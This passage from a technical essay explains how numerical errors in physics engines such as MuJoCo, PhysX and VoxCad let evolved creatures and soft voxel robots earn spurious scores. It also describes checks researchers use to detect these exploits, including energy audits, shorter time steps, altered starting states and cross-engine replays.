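| Hard contact, repeated sweeps | Bullet, PhysX, ODE, DART | Fast parts sink in by up to speed × time step; errors remain if the sweeps stop early; friction depends slightly on direction |
| Soft contact, convex optimization | MuJoCo, Drake | Parts under load sink in; sliding parts get a push before they touch |
| Hard contact, enforced at the next position | Dojo | No overlap from landing speed, but the equations are harder to solve |

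The second error of soft contact is that a sliding body can be pushed before it touches a surface. According to Abuelsamen, the push can begin at a distance of about the time step × the friction coefficient × the sliding speed. With a step of 0.01 s and a friction coefficient of 1, the ground would push on a foot sliding at 1 m/s while the foot was still 1 cm above it. *Jade* (2023) describes the same fault in MuJoCo, where two solids can push on each other even as they move apart. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* also mentions unphysical effects in MuJoCo when contacts slip. It isn't clear that a creature could gain energy from this error, but it could give bodies that skid an advantage over bodies that step.

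How far a part sinks under load depends mainly on the stiffness chosen for the contact, and an experimenter who keeps an engine's default settings is also making that choice. Abuelsamen cites a test in which a dropped simulated humanoid sank tens of millimetres into the floor in MuJoCo but not at all in Dojo. He warns against ranking engines by such figures, because researchers have measured them with different objects and loads.

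These errors may matter little to an ordinary walking robot. In tests by Le Lidec and colleagues, the choice of contact method hardly affected the speed of a four-legged robot on flat ground, and differences appeared only on rough, slippery terrain. The errors are a bigger concern for evolution than for an engineer with a fixed robot and a sensible gait, because evolution tries bodies and movements that nobody has tested and keeps the ones that score best. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can likewise favour controllers that exploit numerical errors.

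Experimenters can keep evolution away from the settings where an engine fails. *Evolving the Complete Muscle* (2026) evolves the muscles of simulated bodies in MuJoCo. It limits each muscle's strength and maximum speed to between 0.5 and 1.5 times their normal values, partly to keep the simulation stable. *Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025) evolves a robot arm in MuJoCo and penalizes collisions. Bounds like these would have kept many of Taylor and Massey's creatures from exploding, but they also rule out unusual bodies that might have worked.

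Readers can no longer tell from an engine's name which errors to expect. Isaac Lab can run PhysX or a version of MuJoCo's solver, and the two make different errors in contact. Published descriptions variously classify Drake as a spring-and-damper, hard-contact or soft-contact engine. Abuelsamen therefore asks researchers to report the solver as well as the engine.

The time step matters as much. Abuelsamen describes a benchmark in which a simulated hand had to keep hold of an object in four engines. The longest time step at which the hand kept its grip was about 500 times as long in one engine as in another. MuJoCo did best, but its developers ran the benchmark, and they said that the game engines might have done better with more tuning. Yet none of the papers that introduce the engines in Abuelsamen's survey states a default time step, and only two report how deeply solids overlap.

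Engines can easily measure the overlap. NVIDIA, which makes PhysX, has published code for training robots to assemble parts. The code calculates the penetration depth and reduces the reward as that depth approaches a millimetre. An experimenter could do the same for an evolving walker's feet, so that the creature would lose points for sinking into the ground before it could gain any from being pushed out.

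## Soft voxel robots: unexpected gaits and vibrating bodies

Unlike Sims's creatures, which could bend only at their joints, a voxel robot has no joints and moves by changing shape as some of its soft cubes swell and shrink. To simulate one, a program has to calculate the forces between hundreds of cubes at every time step, so researchers have a strong reason to make the steps as long as they can. In one system, tiny robots evolved that travelled quickly only because their time steps were too long.

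### How VoxCad simulates a soft body

Many experiments with voxel robots use VoxCad, an open-source simulator from Cornell University. As Hiller and Lipson explain in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects* (2012), it treats each voxel as a point that has mass and can turn. A springy beam joins this point to each neighbouring voxel, up to six in all, and resists stretching, bending and twisting. If two neighbours have stiffnesses *E*₁ and *E*₂, the beam between them gets the stiffness

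2*E*₁*E*₂ / (*E*₁ + *E*₂),

as if two half-length springs were joined end to end. A beam between a soft voxel and one ten times as stiff is therefore only 1.8 times as stiff as a beam between two soft ones.

Muscles are voxels whose beams change their resting length. VoxCad drives them with a simulated "temperature" that rises and falls in a regular wave. Muscle material swells or shrinks with the temperature, pushing or pulling on its neighbours, while passive material deforms only when something else moves it.

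Hiller and Lipson call their integrator "double Euler", but their equations are the semi-implicit Euler method, which doesn't steadily add energy to a vibrating spring. They preferred it to a Runge–Kutta method because friction makes voxels stick and slip abruptly, and the trial calculations within a Runge–Kutta step handle these abrupt changes poorly.

The simulated ground acts as a spring, pushing back on any voxel that sinks into it, and is as stiff as that voxel. A stiffer floor would have required shorter time steps. Hiller and Lipson acknowledge that this "allows significant floor penetration in some cases" but consider the general behaviour appropriate. Friction holds a voxel in place until the sideways force on it exceeds a certain fraction of the force pressing it down.

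Researchers tested the simulator on beams fixed at one end. The tip of a thin beam sagged by 0.822 mm, compared with 0.823 mm in theory, and its vibration frequencies were within about 4 to 10 per cent of the theoretical ones. These results are good for such a fast program, but the tests didn't include contact with the ground, where the problems later occurred.

### A network that assigns the materials

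A 10 × 10 × 10 grid has 1,000 places for a voxel, and the most direct genotype lists the contents of each place separately. *Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) compared a genotype of this kind, with 5,000 independent values, to a compositional pattern-producing network, a small network that computes the contents of each place from its position.

The program runs the network once for every place in the grid, using its three coordinates and its distance from the centre as inputs. One output determines whether the place contains a voxel. Four more outputs stand for four materials, and the voxel gets the material with the highest output. If the body is in several pieces, the program keeps only the most central one.

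Neighbouring places have similar coordinates, so the network usually gives them the same material, and large muscles form easily. The network's nodes apply simple mathematical functions, which produce regular patterns. A bell-shaped function of the left–right coordinate gives both sides of the body the same material, and a sine wave gives repeated stripes. Each run starts with simple networks, and mutations gradually add nodes and connections.

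One mutation to such a network can change the whole body. If the mutation lowers the output that determines whether a voxel exists, a robot of several hundred voxels can produce offspring with only a handful. With the direct genotype, evolution would have to remove those voxels more or less one by one.

### The 2013 experiment

Two of the four materials were muscles that changed volume by 20 per cent in a fixed rhythm, one swelling while the other shrank. The remaining two were passive, one soft and one stiff. A cube that gains 20 per cent in volume becomes only about 6 per cent longer on each side, so a robot needed many muscle voxels working together to make a large movement. The robots had no sensors and no separate controller, so the arrangement of materials determined how they moved.

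Cheney and colleagues did 35 runs for each treatment, or combination of settings. Each run had a population of 30 and lasted 1,000 generations, so each treatment involved about a million trials. A robot's score was how far its centre of mass was from its starting point after ten muscle cycles. Falling over could add to the score, but a solid column ten voxels tall would gain only about five voxel lengths that way.

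The pattern-producing networks led to much faster robots than the direct genotype did. Robots from the direct genotype barely improved over 1,000 generations. Their voxels looked randomly scattered, and neighbouring muscles often worked against each other. Cheney and colleagues asked several scientists to design robots by hand with the same materials. None of their designs beat the evolved robots, but too few people took part for this to be more than an anecdote.

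The researchers sorted the common gaits into six types.

| Gait | How the robot moves |
|---|---|
| L-Walker | Bends a blocky, L-shaped body at the corner, as if it had a hinge there |
| Incher | Arches its back to bring its rear leg forward, then stretches out flat |
| Push-Pull | Pushes with a large hind leg, then tips or twists its front end to pull itself along |
| Jitter | Bounces the back of a long body up and down, which pushes it forward |
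| Jumper | Springs upright into the air and tilts so that it lands further on |
| Wings | Swings two arms forward, then pushes them down and out to the sides |

The materials limited which gaits could evolve. With a single muscle material, robots could only jump or bounce, and they soon stopped improving. Adding a soft passive material made them significantly faster, and so did then adding a second muscle. Adding a stiff material made no significant difference to speed, although a few robots used it as bone in long legs and galloped.

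### What the penalties changed

In three treatments, the score included a penalty for the robot's total number of voxels, its number of connections between voxels, or its amount of muscle. The program multiplied the distance travelled by

1 − (amount used / maximum possible amount).

Under the penalty for voxels, a robot that filled 400 of the grid's 1,000 places scored 60 per cent of the distance it travelled, and one that filled all of them scored zero.

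The penalties changed the bodies more than the speeds. Robots used more voxels when there was no penalty, and more passive material when only muscle was penalized. The penalty for muscle made the robots significantly slower, but progress over the generations was broadly similar in all four treatments. The gaits differed more clearly. L-Walkers were more common without a penalty for voxels, and Jitters, Jumpers and Wings did not evolve in any of the 35 runs without a penalty.

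A penalty for voxels also favours small bodies. A ten-voxel robot keeps 99 per cent of its distance after the penalty, so it beats a 400-voxel robot that travels one and a half times as far. The penalty would therefore increase the reward for an exploit that depends on having few voxels.

### Why a smaller body can take longer steps

A row of equal masses joined by springs shows how body size affects the time step. Let each mass be *m* and each spring's stiffness *k*. The row vibrates fastest when neighbouring masses move in opposite directions. As with the swinging limb, semi-implicit Euler fails when *ωh* exceeds 2, so this fastest vibration limits the time step. For a row of *N* masses in the air, the limit is

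longest stable step = √(*m*/*k*) / cos(90°/*N*).

The table gives this limit as a multiple of √(*m*/*k*). The last column includes a ground spring of the same stiffness under the lowest mass, as in VoxCad.

| Masses in the row | Limit in the air | Limit on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Very many | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A simulation can use longer time steps for a short row of voxels than for a long one, because a mass at the end of a row has only one spring pulling it back, while a mass in the middle has two. Contact with the ground adds a spring at the end, which noticeably reduces the longest stable time step only if the row is short. A program that chooses its time step from the body's own springs and ignores the ground can therefore choose one that is stable for a two-voxel robot in the air but unstable when the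 robot lands. This would hardly ever happen with a large robot.

The quantity √(*m*/*k*) is also the time a pulse takes to travel from one mass to the next. *Mechanical Models II*, part of the manual for the biomechanics simulator ArtiSynth, gives the same limit for deformable bodies in general. The time step should be no longer than a pulse takes to cross the smallest element. For a 1 cm voxel with the density of water and a rubbery stiffness of 5 MPa, the limit is about 0.14 milliseconds, or about 7,000 steps per simulated second. If the material is 100 times as stiff, the simulation needs ten times as many steps.

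In three dimensions, a voxel can have up to six neighbours. Itasca's *Timestep Determination*, from the documentation of an engineering simulator, gives the longest stable time step as proportional to the square root of the ratio between a body's mass and the total stiffness acting on it. By that rule, a voxel with one neighbour could be simulated with a time step about 2.4 times as long as a voxel with six. A cube of 27 voxels already contains one with six neighbours, so growing the robot from 27 voxels to 1,000 would not require a shorter time step for stability.

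### The vibrating robots

Lehman and colleagues report that the simulator in Cheney's soft-robot work estimated a suitable time step from the number of cells in the robot. It used shorter steps for robots with more cells because these were assumed to be less stable. Small robots were simulated with longer steps, which saved computing time.

Robots with only a few cells then evolved, and the program simulated them in long time steps. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between one step and the next, before the program could detect the contact. The physics engine applied an upward force to remove the overlap, which gave the robots spurious energy and made them vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

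A single voxel landing on a spring shows how this can happen even when the step is short enough to be stable. In this example, the step is 1.2 × √(*m*/*k*), which is within both limits for the two-mass row, and there is no gravity or damping. The voxel leaves the ground with about 55 per cent more energy than it arrived with if it touches down exactly as a step ends, but with about 29 per cent less if it touches down halfway through a step. A robot that lands at random moments therefore gains little, so an exploit requires a body that keeps landing at moments when it gains energy.

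Lehman and colleagues don't explain how an upward push became forward travel. Course notes from the University of Illinois describe one way this can happen, using a simulated ball that rolls over hills. A long time step puts the ball inside a hill, and when the program corrects this, the ball ends up on the far side and rolls on faster, so it jumps further at each step. The robots moved over flat ground, so friction probably played a larger part. A voxel deep in the ground presses hard against it, so friction holds the voxel in place until the ground pushes it out. A lopsided body could pivot around the stuck voxel, then swing forward once the voxel is free.

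### The published rule is different

The rule in Hiller and Lipson's paper doesn't depend on the number of voxels. VoxCad finds the beam with the highest natural frequency, using the beam's stiffness *k* and the lighter of the two masses it joins, and keeps the time step below

√(*m*/*k*) / 2π.

This rule gives robots of the same material the same time step, whether they have two voxels or 1,000. The step is less than a sixth of the limit for a long row of masses. With a step this short, a badly timed landing on VoxCad's ground could add at most 1 or 2 per cent to a voxel's energy, and even slight damping would remove the added energy.

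A small robot could still get a longer time step by containing no stiff material. If the stiff material is ten times as stiff as the rest, a robot without it can be simulated with time steps 3.2 times as long. But the simulated ground is also softer under a soft voxel, so the landing would be simulated as accurately as before.

The exploit therefore doesn't seem possible under the published rule. All four people who wrote *Unshackling Evolution* (2013) also co-wrote the anthology, and one of them, Lipson, helped to write VoxCad, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood the program. The version they used probably set its time step differently. The paper doesn't settle the matter, because it describes neither the vibrating robots nor a change to the time step.

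### What the three repairs did

The researchers increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, raised the minimum body size, and calculated the time step differently to reduce penetration. These changes would have worked in different ways, and Lehman and colleagues don't say how much each contributed.

**Ground damping** removes energy that a voxel gains from landing. It would have been unreliable as the only fix because damping, like drag on a thin plate, can speed a part up when the time step is long. With critical damping, the least that stops a spring from bouncing, this happens when the time step exceeds √(*m*/*k*), where *m* is the mass and *k* is the spring stiffness. Damping also takes energy from robots that bounce legitimately.

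A minimum body size rules out the smallest robots, which got the longest time steps. It is easy to add, but it doesn't fix the fault, and it excludes small robots that might have walked properly. The smallest robot allowed still gets the longest time step, so the minimum has to be high enough to make that step safe.

Using a shorter time step for small robots removes the cause and still takes little computing time. Computing time depends on the number of voxels multiplied by the number of steps, so a five-voxel robot simulated with ten times as many steps as a 500-voxel robot needs only about a tenth of the computing time. The original shortcut saved the most steps on the robots that already took the least computing time.

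### Telling a bounce from the exploit

A vibrating robot is exploiting a simulation error if the energy that moves it comes from the error rather than from its muscles. Vibration alone isn't evidence of this, since a real phone can creep across a table as it vibrates. Jitters bounce forward using their muscles. They also have long bodies with a large back section, while the robots that vibrate have only a few cells.

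The most direct test is to add up the work the ground does on the robot during each contact. Real ground that doesn't move can return the energy a robot put into it, but no more. If a simulated robot repeatedly gets more energy from the ground than it put in, the physics is wrong, even if the gait looks natural.

Another test is to hold the muscles still while the robot is moving. A legitimate bounce should soon die away, but a vibration that gets energy from the ground may continue. The test can miss an exploit if the robot needs its muscles to keep landing at the right moments. The rhythm of the bounce is a weaker clue because, although a legitimate bounce usually follows the muscle cycle, a soft body can also vibrate at a natural frequency.

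A researcher can also repeat the trial with a shorter time step. The vibrating robots should slow down sharply because their lowest cells no longer sink so far. But a soft robot that exploits nothing can also behave differently. In *Timestep changes soft robot behavior*, a post on the SOFA simulator's forum, a user reports that a robot under constant cable forces came to rest in a quite different position when the step was cut from 0.01 to 0.001. A moderate change in speed is therefore only weak evidence of an exploit. It is much stronger evidence if the robot stops travelling altogether.

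### Later versions of VoxCad

In later VoxCad experiments, described in *Evolving Soft Robots in Tight Spaces*, Cheney, Bongard and Lipson put robots in a cage and rewarded them for squeezing out through holes narrower than their largest possible bodies. To keep robots from passing through the bars, they checked every voxel for collisions at every step, instead of only those on the surface. This made some simulations up to six times slower.

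The same task had a scoring loophole, because a small enough robot could walk out of the cage. The researchers therefore rewarded size as a second goal, and when they chose the best robot of each run, they considered only robots with a cross-section as wide as the grid in both directions. The two goals conflicted. One robot got 611 of its 1,130 voxels out, while the largest filled all 1,331 places in the grid but got only 60 voxels out.

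In *Material properties affect evolution's ability to exploit morphological computation*, Corucci, Cheney and colleagues evolved robots that grew towards lights. Partly to keep the simulation stable, they limited how much a voxel could grow or shrink in one time step and stopped it from shrinking below a tenth of its normal width. They also let each robot settle for half a second before it began to grow.

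Such changes don't necessarily reach other users, because a repair in one version of a physics engine could easily be missing from another. Kriegman, Cappelle and colleagues (2017), in *Simulating the Evolution of Soft and Rigid-Body Robots*, introduced Evosoro, a package that makes it easier to evolve robots with VoxCad's physics engine, Voxelyze. Different projects had modified the engine separately, so Evosoro included several versions of it, which the researchers called "not ideal".

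A check for simulations that blow up wouldn't catch the vibrating robots either. Code by Abdel-Rahman (2020), based on Voxelyze, stops when a beam has stretched by more than 100 times its original length. A robot that vibrates by sinking slightly into the ground and hopping out again stretches its beams far less than that.

### Evolution Gym

Evolution Gym, or Evogym, avoids the cause of the vibrating exploit by using the same time step for every robot, so a robot can't get a longer step by having fewer voxels. The simulator takes 1,500 steps per simulated second, 30 for each command from the controller (Bhatia, Jackson and colleagues, 2021, *Evolution Gym*). Each voxel is a square of springs with diagonal braces.

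Evogym still handles contact with penalty springs. To save computing time, the program calculates the spring force before each time step and holds it constant during the step. This can push a voxel too hard, although short steps limit the error.

Evogym also has safeguards against extreme changes of shape. If a spring stretches or shrinks by more than 25 per cent, or 3 per cent in rigid voxels, the program moves its ends to reduce the strain. Strong muscles can still overcome this correction, so the program also checks whether the robot has folded into itself. If it has, the program deducts three points and restarts the task. Muscles move gradually towards the length that the controller sets, which favours long, smooth movements over abrupt twitches.

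Some strange movements in Evogym are not exploits. Robotics 24/7's *Evolution Gym at MIT CSAIL Gets Soft Robots Into Shape* describes a robot that often dived forward to catch a block falling behind it. The dive gained the robot nothing, so the problem was that the search had failed to find a better design.

### Soft bodies with skeletons

Simulating bone as very stiff voxels would make the time-step problem much worse. In *Generating Freeform Endoskeletal Robots*, Li, Kong and Kriegman (2025) note that the "bone" in the 2013 experiment was only about ten times as stiff as the "fat", while real animal bone is about ten million times as stiff. Voxels that stiff would need time steps about 3,200 times shorter than fat voxels of the same size and density. Stiffer bone would not have helped the 2013 robots anyway, because without joints it stopped the muscles from bending the body.

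Li and colleagues therefore simulated bones as rigid bodies with joints and surrounded them with soft voxels, so the stiffness of bone no longer limits the time step. Their simulator runs many calculations in parallel and handles bodies with hundreds of thousands of voxels. It doesn't calculate collisions between bones, so the program covers any exposed bone with soft tissue, and designs can't have external claws, horns or shells.

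Faster hardware also makes it less tempting to use a longer time step. In 2012, VoxCad simulated about half a million voxels per second on a single processor thread. *A Massively-Parallel 3D Simulator for Soft and Hybrid Robots* (2022) describes a program for soft and partly rigid robots that processes more than a billion elements per second on a consumer graphics card.

On flat ground, the robots with skeletons evolved into fast snakes with only two joints. Li and colleagues ran the experiment for 100 generations to see whether legs would appear, but none did. The score rewarded travelling, so the snakes were a legitimate solution. The researchers then penalized robots for the proportion of their bodies within 5 cm of the ground, and robots that lifted themselves on legs evolved. Rougher ground also produced more complex bodies under the original score, including some with broad feet that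 pushed against the sides of potholes.

Li and colleagues trained a shared controller for all the robots, with a reward that didn't favour any fixed direction. At each moment, a robot earned points for moving away from its starting point in the direction it had already travelled, so a good walker could score well whichever way it set off. It lost points for moving back towards the start, but only up to a small maximum. The published formula may therefore have a loophole, because a robot that lunges forward and then returns to its starting point gains points overall if the lunge earns more than the maximum deduction. Li and colleagues don't report a robot that did this. They also penalized robots for standing still, but that would not have prevented it.

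Reports from 2025 and 2026 of soft robots that exploit faulty ground contact are hard to find. This is weak evidence that the problem has gone away, because the 2013 paper did not mention the vibrating robots, which appeared in print only in the anthology five years later.

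## Checking whether a high score is real

A vibrating voxel robot and a good walker can get the same score, because the score measures only distance travelled. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to examine how the creature moved, where its energy came from, and whether it still does well when the simulation changes slightly. The checks below are ordered roughly from least effort to most.

Many checks on a high score need an exact repeat of the trial, which takes more than a saved genotype. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried restarting PhysX from a saved state while bodies were touching. The restarted motion drifted millimetres to centimetres from the original, because the engine carries hidden information about contacts from one step to the next. They got exact repeats only by rerunning each trial from its first step. An experimenter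 who wants to examine a champion, the best creature of a generation or run, should therefore keep its genotype, the random seed, every setting and the engine's version.

### Score jumps, videos and logs

Looking through the scores is an easy way to spot possible exploits. Krčah's tenfold jump in height came from creatures that were falling over. In *Evolution of sustained foraging in 3D environments with physics*, Chaumont and Adami write that an unusually fit creature, especially early in a run, is usually a sign of a bad strategy. Their creatures had to reach food 10 m away. Some threw themselves violently into the air, hopped about at random and happened to land near it.

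A sudden jump in the scores can come from an exploit or a real improvement. To find out which, the experimenter can trace the creature's ancestors back to the generation where the score rose and compare parent and offspring. Looking for jumps will miss an exploit that improves gradually, like poles that get a little taller each generation, or one that was already common at the start.

Watching the best creatures takes minutes. Chaumont and Adami ran the first stage of their experiment 400 times, looked at the evolved creature from each run, and picked one to start the next stage. A person can easily spot a tower that topples or a chain that unfolds, but not a swimmer that gets a fifth of its energy from a numerical error. Zhou and colleagues point out that an error can last a single time step and fall between two frames of a video, so the video shows an object flying but not what launched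 it. Software that judges videos doesn't solve this. *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (2025) compares several methods that score videos for correct physics. If a method's scores for correct and faulty clips overlap heavily, a middling score is weak evidence of whether a clip is faulty.

A log of the fastest speed and the deepest penetration at each time step shows much that is hard to see in a video. A useful limit on speed is √(2*gh*), the speed a body reaches in free fall from height *h*, which is 4.4 m/s from 1 m. The limit needs some slack, since the tip of a toppling pole lands about 22 per cent faster than a stone dropped from the same height. Zhou and colleagues allowed 50 per cent above free-fall speed when they ran 13 collision scenes, none with a robot, in PhysX, MuJoCo and a research simulator called Rigid IPC. Only one scene in one engine exceeded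 that limit. In PhysX, a heavy cube landed on a light one, the overlap reached 32 mm, and the light cube shot out at 63 m/s, 4.7 times the free-fall speed. For a creature with muscles, the experimenter has to raise the limit by whatever speed the muscles could add.

Penetration has no natural limit of this kind. In *CENIC*, which introduces an integrator for robot simulation, Kurtz and Castro (2025) dropped an unpowered model of the four-legged robot Spot on the ground. It sank up to 3.1 cm in MuJoCo with 1 ms steps and default settings, and 6.4 mm with their integrator. It is suspicious if a creature's feet sink much deeper than a limp body of the same weight does in the same engine.

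These logs show launches, explosions and creatures that vibrate in the ground. The experimenter can also log the number of solver warnings, which Taylor and Massey used to end trials. A slow, steady energy leak or a scoring loophole may still leave every speed and depth looking normal.

### An energy audit

An energy audit compares the energy a creature has with the energy it could have got from legitimate sources:

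unexplained energy = energy at the end − (energy at the start + muscle work − losses).

The energy at the start and end includes energy of motion, energy due to height, and energy stored in any springs. The losses are the energy the creature loses to friction, drag, damping and impacts. The table shows an energy audit of three invented 10 kg creatures over a ten-second trial. The first and third walk at 1 m/s, and the second is a 10 m pole that topples.

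| Energy in joules | Steady walker | Falling tower | Twitching creature |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 490 | 30 |
| Work done by muscles | +60 | 0 | +60 |
| Losses | −56 | −480 | −140 |
| Expected at the end | 34 | 10 | −50 |
| Measured at the end | 35 | 10 | 35 |
| **Unexplained** | **+1** | **0** | **+85** |

The twitching creature's energy losses reveal the fault in the simulation. It began with 30 J and its muscles supplied only 60 J, but it lost 140 J, so the simulator must have created the rest. The creature's final energy alone would not show this, because the legitimate walker ends with the same amount.

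An energy audit detects only spurious energy. The tower passes because all its energy came from the height at which the program placed it. A one-push swimmer and a creature that unfolds would also pass, since real muscle work drives both.

The audit can miss even that if the program measures muscle work incorrectly. The springy muscle from the Euler example should supply no net energy over a full swing. But if the program multiplies the muscle's force by the limb's average speed during a step and by the step's duration, the result always equals the change in the limb's kinetic energy when no other force acts. The audit then counts all the spurious energy as muscle work and detects none of it. The program should instead multiply the average of the muscle's force at the start and end of the step by the distance the limb moved. The muscle work then adds up to zero whenever the limb returns to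 the same position, and all the energy that explicit Euler added shows up as unexplained.

Energy losses from drag and friction are worth checking separately. In still water and on fixed ground, an energy gain from either is always an error, like the one that sped up thin plates under explicit Euler. Tracking momentum in the same way would expose a jumper whose parts push each other with unequal forces, since only gravity, the ground and the water can change its total momentum.

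### How much unexplained energy is too much

No simulator balances energy exactly, so the experimenter needs to know how far an error could change the ranking. The steady walker in the table covers 10 m on 60 J of muscle work, or 6 J per metre. At that rate, its unexplained 1 J would move it about 17 cm. That hardly matters if the next-best creature is 2 m behind, but it could decide the order if the gap is 10 cm. The twitching creature's score is meaningless because its unexplained 85 J exceeds all the work its muscles did.

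The running total matters as well as the final figure, because a simulator can create energy when a foot lands and destroy the same amount later, and a creature might gain distance in between. A negative total, like those fully implicit methods produce, can handicap fast gaits but can't supply energy for an exploit.

A passive test shows how much error to expect from the engine itself. Kurtz and Castro dropped a 0.1 kg ball from 1 m onto ground that absorbed no energy, so the ball should have kept bouncing to the same height. After ten seconds and 11 bounces, they measured how far its energy had drifted. The error shrank in proportion to the time step with one of their methods, and in proportion to its square with the other. *GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests that compares simulators with measured real motion, uses a swinging pendulum in much the same way. It calculates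 the fraction of its energy that the pendulum loses, so a negative result would mean the engine had created energy. If a champion's energy error is much larger than such a passive test would suggest, its way of moving probably triggers an error that ordinary motion doesn't.

### Shorter time steps

Researchers can check a high score by rerunning the champion with half the time step, which takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary trial. An exploit that depends on long steps, such as the vibration of the small voxel robots, should then lose much of its advantage.

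An experimenter who retests a creature with a shorter time step has to keep its controller running at the original rate. Sims ran his controllers twice per time step, so halving the step alone would have made signals travel through a creature's neurons twice as fast. A creature that walked without exploiting the simulation might then fall over because its timing had changed.

If the error in the score is proportional to the time step, two trials are enough to estimate the score without it:

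score with no error ≈ 2 × (score with half the step) − (score with the full step).

Suppose a creature travels 9 m with the normal time step and 6 m with half of it. If the error is proportional to the time step, the creature would travel an estimated 3 m without the error, and about 4.5 m with a quarter of the normal time step. If a third trial confirms the 4.5 m, two thirds of the original score came from the length of the time step. The third trial is worth running because contact often breaks this pattern, as a slightly different time step can change when a foot lands.

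Halving the time step only once can also miss errors. Kurtz and Castro recorded a real robot dropping kitchen utensils into a thin-walled bin and tipping them onto a wire dish rack, then repeated its movements in simulation. With fixed steps of 20, 10 and 2 ms, they saw errors such as objects rattling or passing through each other. The visible errors did not all disappear until the step was cut to 1 ms, so comparing 20 ms with 10 ms would have compared two faulty simulations. Their integrator calculates each step once at full length and again as two half-steps, and shortens the step if the two answers differ too much.

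A score that has stopped changing as the time step shrinks can still be unrealistic. Shorter steps bring the result closer to the exact solution of the simulator's equations, but those equations may describe the world badly. Kurtz and Castro distinguish this modelling error from numerical error. For example, they describe an early push that sliding bodies get in MuJoCo and in one of Drake's contact methods. The push grows with the damping setting and doesn't vanish as the time step shrinks, so a skidding creature could benefit from it at any step length. Shorter steps also don't fix scoring loopholes or simulated water that never moves.

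### Different starts and longer trials

Some exploits depend on exactly when a foot lands within a time step. Raising the creature by a millimetre or turning it by a degree changes that timing and can expose the exploit. Software testers call this approach fuzzing when they run a program on many slightly altered inputs to find faults. *PHYFU* (2023) fuzzes physics engines by altering a simulation's starting state and comparing the result with the original run. It found errors in positions and velocities.

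If a champion does well from its usual start but badly from most of 20 altered ones, its score isn't reliable. This doesn't prove an exploit, because a legitimate gait can be just as sensitive to its starting state. The spread of the 20 scores also helps in interpreting the time-step test, because motion with many contacts is chaotic and tiny differences grow. If altered starts change the score by 2 m, a change of 1 m after halving the step is weak evidence of an exploit. An exploit that works from any start, such as a body that vibrates continuously, will pass this check.

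Chaumont and Adami varied the position of the food instead. They tested their foragers on maps of 112 food positions and found "zones of confusion", areas where a creature wiggled on the spot although it could sense the food. They noted that early in evolution the fittest creatures were the luckiest ones, because food lay where their one way of moving took them.

Running the champion for 100 seconds instead of ten exposes one-off tricks that an energy audit misses, and testing only the champions this way takes much less computation than running long trials for the whole population. But a creature that draws energy from a numerical error can keep moving for the whole trial, so a longer trial only makes it look better.

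### Another engine

The most laborious check is to repeat the trial in a different engine, because the experimenter has to rebuild the body, joints, muscles and friction. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) shows that each engine has its own simplifications and numerical limits. A creature that relies on one engine's error will therefore probably fail in an engine that doesn't share it.

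Zhou and colleagues started a simulated can 20 mm deep in the floor of a basket. PhysX, with the settings of a popular robot benchmark, pushed it out at 4.2 m/s, while MuJoCo and Bullet pushed it out at about 1 m/s. When they raised Bullet's error-correction setting to 0.8, the can left at 10.2 m/s. Changing that one setting made more difference than changing the engine, so a creature could fail in a second engine merely because the experimenter chose different settings. Different simulators can also share an engine. SAPIEN and Isaac Sim both run PhysX, so a creature that succeeds in both may have exploited the same error in both.

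When two engines disagree, either or both may be wrong. Wang and colleagues compared Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton with motion-capture recordings of real objects in 14 kinds of task. They gave each engine the measured physical properties and left the other settings at their defaults. No engine was accurate in every task. The largest errors came from sudden impacts, which matter for jumping creatures; soft solid bodies, which matter for voxel robots; and fast-moving cloth. Agreement between engines doesn't prove that a result is real either, because they may make the same simplification, and only a physical trial can show whether it mattered.

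### SimuGuard: repeating a trial with one change

Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, published in October 2026, shows how to trace a suspicious result to its cause. The researchers audited trained controllers for robot arms, rather than evolved creatures, on tasks such as putting a can in a basket. Their tool, SimuGuard, records the simulation at every physics step and flags objects that start moving faster than gravity or contact with the robot could make them move. It can then replay the trial exactly or with one setting changed.

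In one trial, a robot put a can in a basket and let go. Within one 4 ms step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although the robot wasn't touching it. The can weighed 10 g, so it had gained 2.4 J of kinetic energy with no physical source. It flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded this as the robot's failure.

The researchers repeated 37 trials in which a can had shot out, keeping everything identical until 0.1 seconds before the event and then changing one setting. When they limited how fast PhysX could push overlapping bodies apart, the can's peak speed was typically 1.4 m/s, and 18 of the 21 failed trials became successes. The can still reached 3.7 m/s when they made it ten times as heavy, and 11.2 m/s when they made the solver do more sweeps. This suggested that the can shot out because of how the engine separated overlapping bodies.

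But the overlap was false. In the trials the researchers traced, the engine reported that the can was about 2 cm inside the basket's wall when the two were typically 1.5 cm apart. PhysX 5.3.1 rejected very small triangles in its distance calculation, and the thin pieces of the wall fell below its fixed threshold. When the researchers recalculated contacts with the smaller threshold of a later version, all 20 false ones disappeared and four real ones remained. One controller then succeeded in 98 of 100 new trials on five container tasks, compared with 89 before.

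The same error had also produced successes. In one controller's trials on the five tasks, 19 successes included an unexplained launch, and ten of these failed when the researchers replayed them with the push limited. Some cans had flown up and landed back in the basket. Nobody had selected for these lucky launches, but an evolutionary program would have kept whatever caused them.

SimuGuard also produces false alarms. Human judges agreed with 37 of 40 flags on the basket task, but on two other benchmarks only 26 and 30 per cent of the flags they checked were real errors. The tool would need changes to audit evolved creatures, because it treats the robot and the object as separate, and a walking creature is both. An energy audit at every step is the natural replacement for creatures.

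### An adversarial agent

In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, also published in October, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) look for errors before any training begins. They don't evolve creatures either. They use AI coding agents, all running the language model Claude Opus 5.5, to write simulations of physical work such as welding, pouring wine and folding laundry. One agent builds a simulation, four others audit it, and the builder fixes the errors they find. This happens three times for each simulation.

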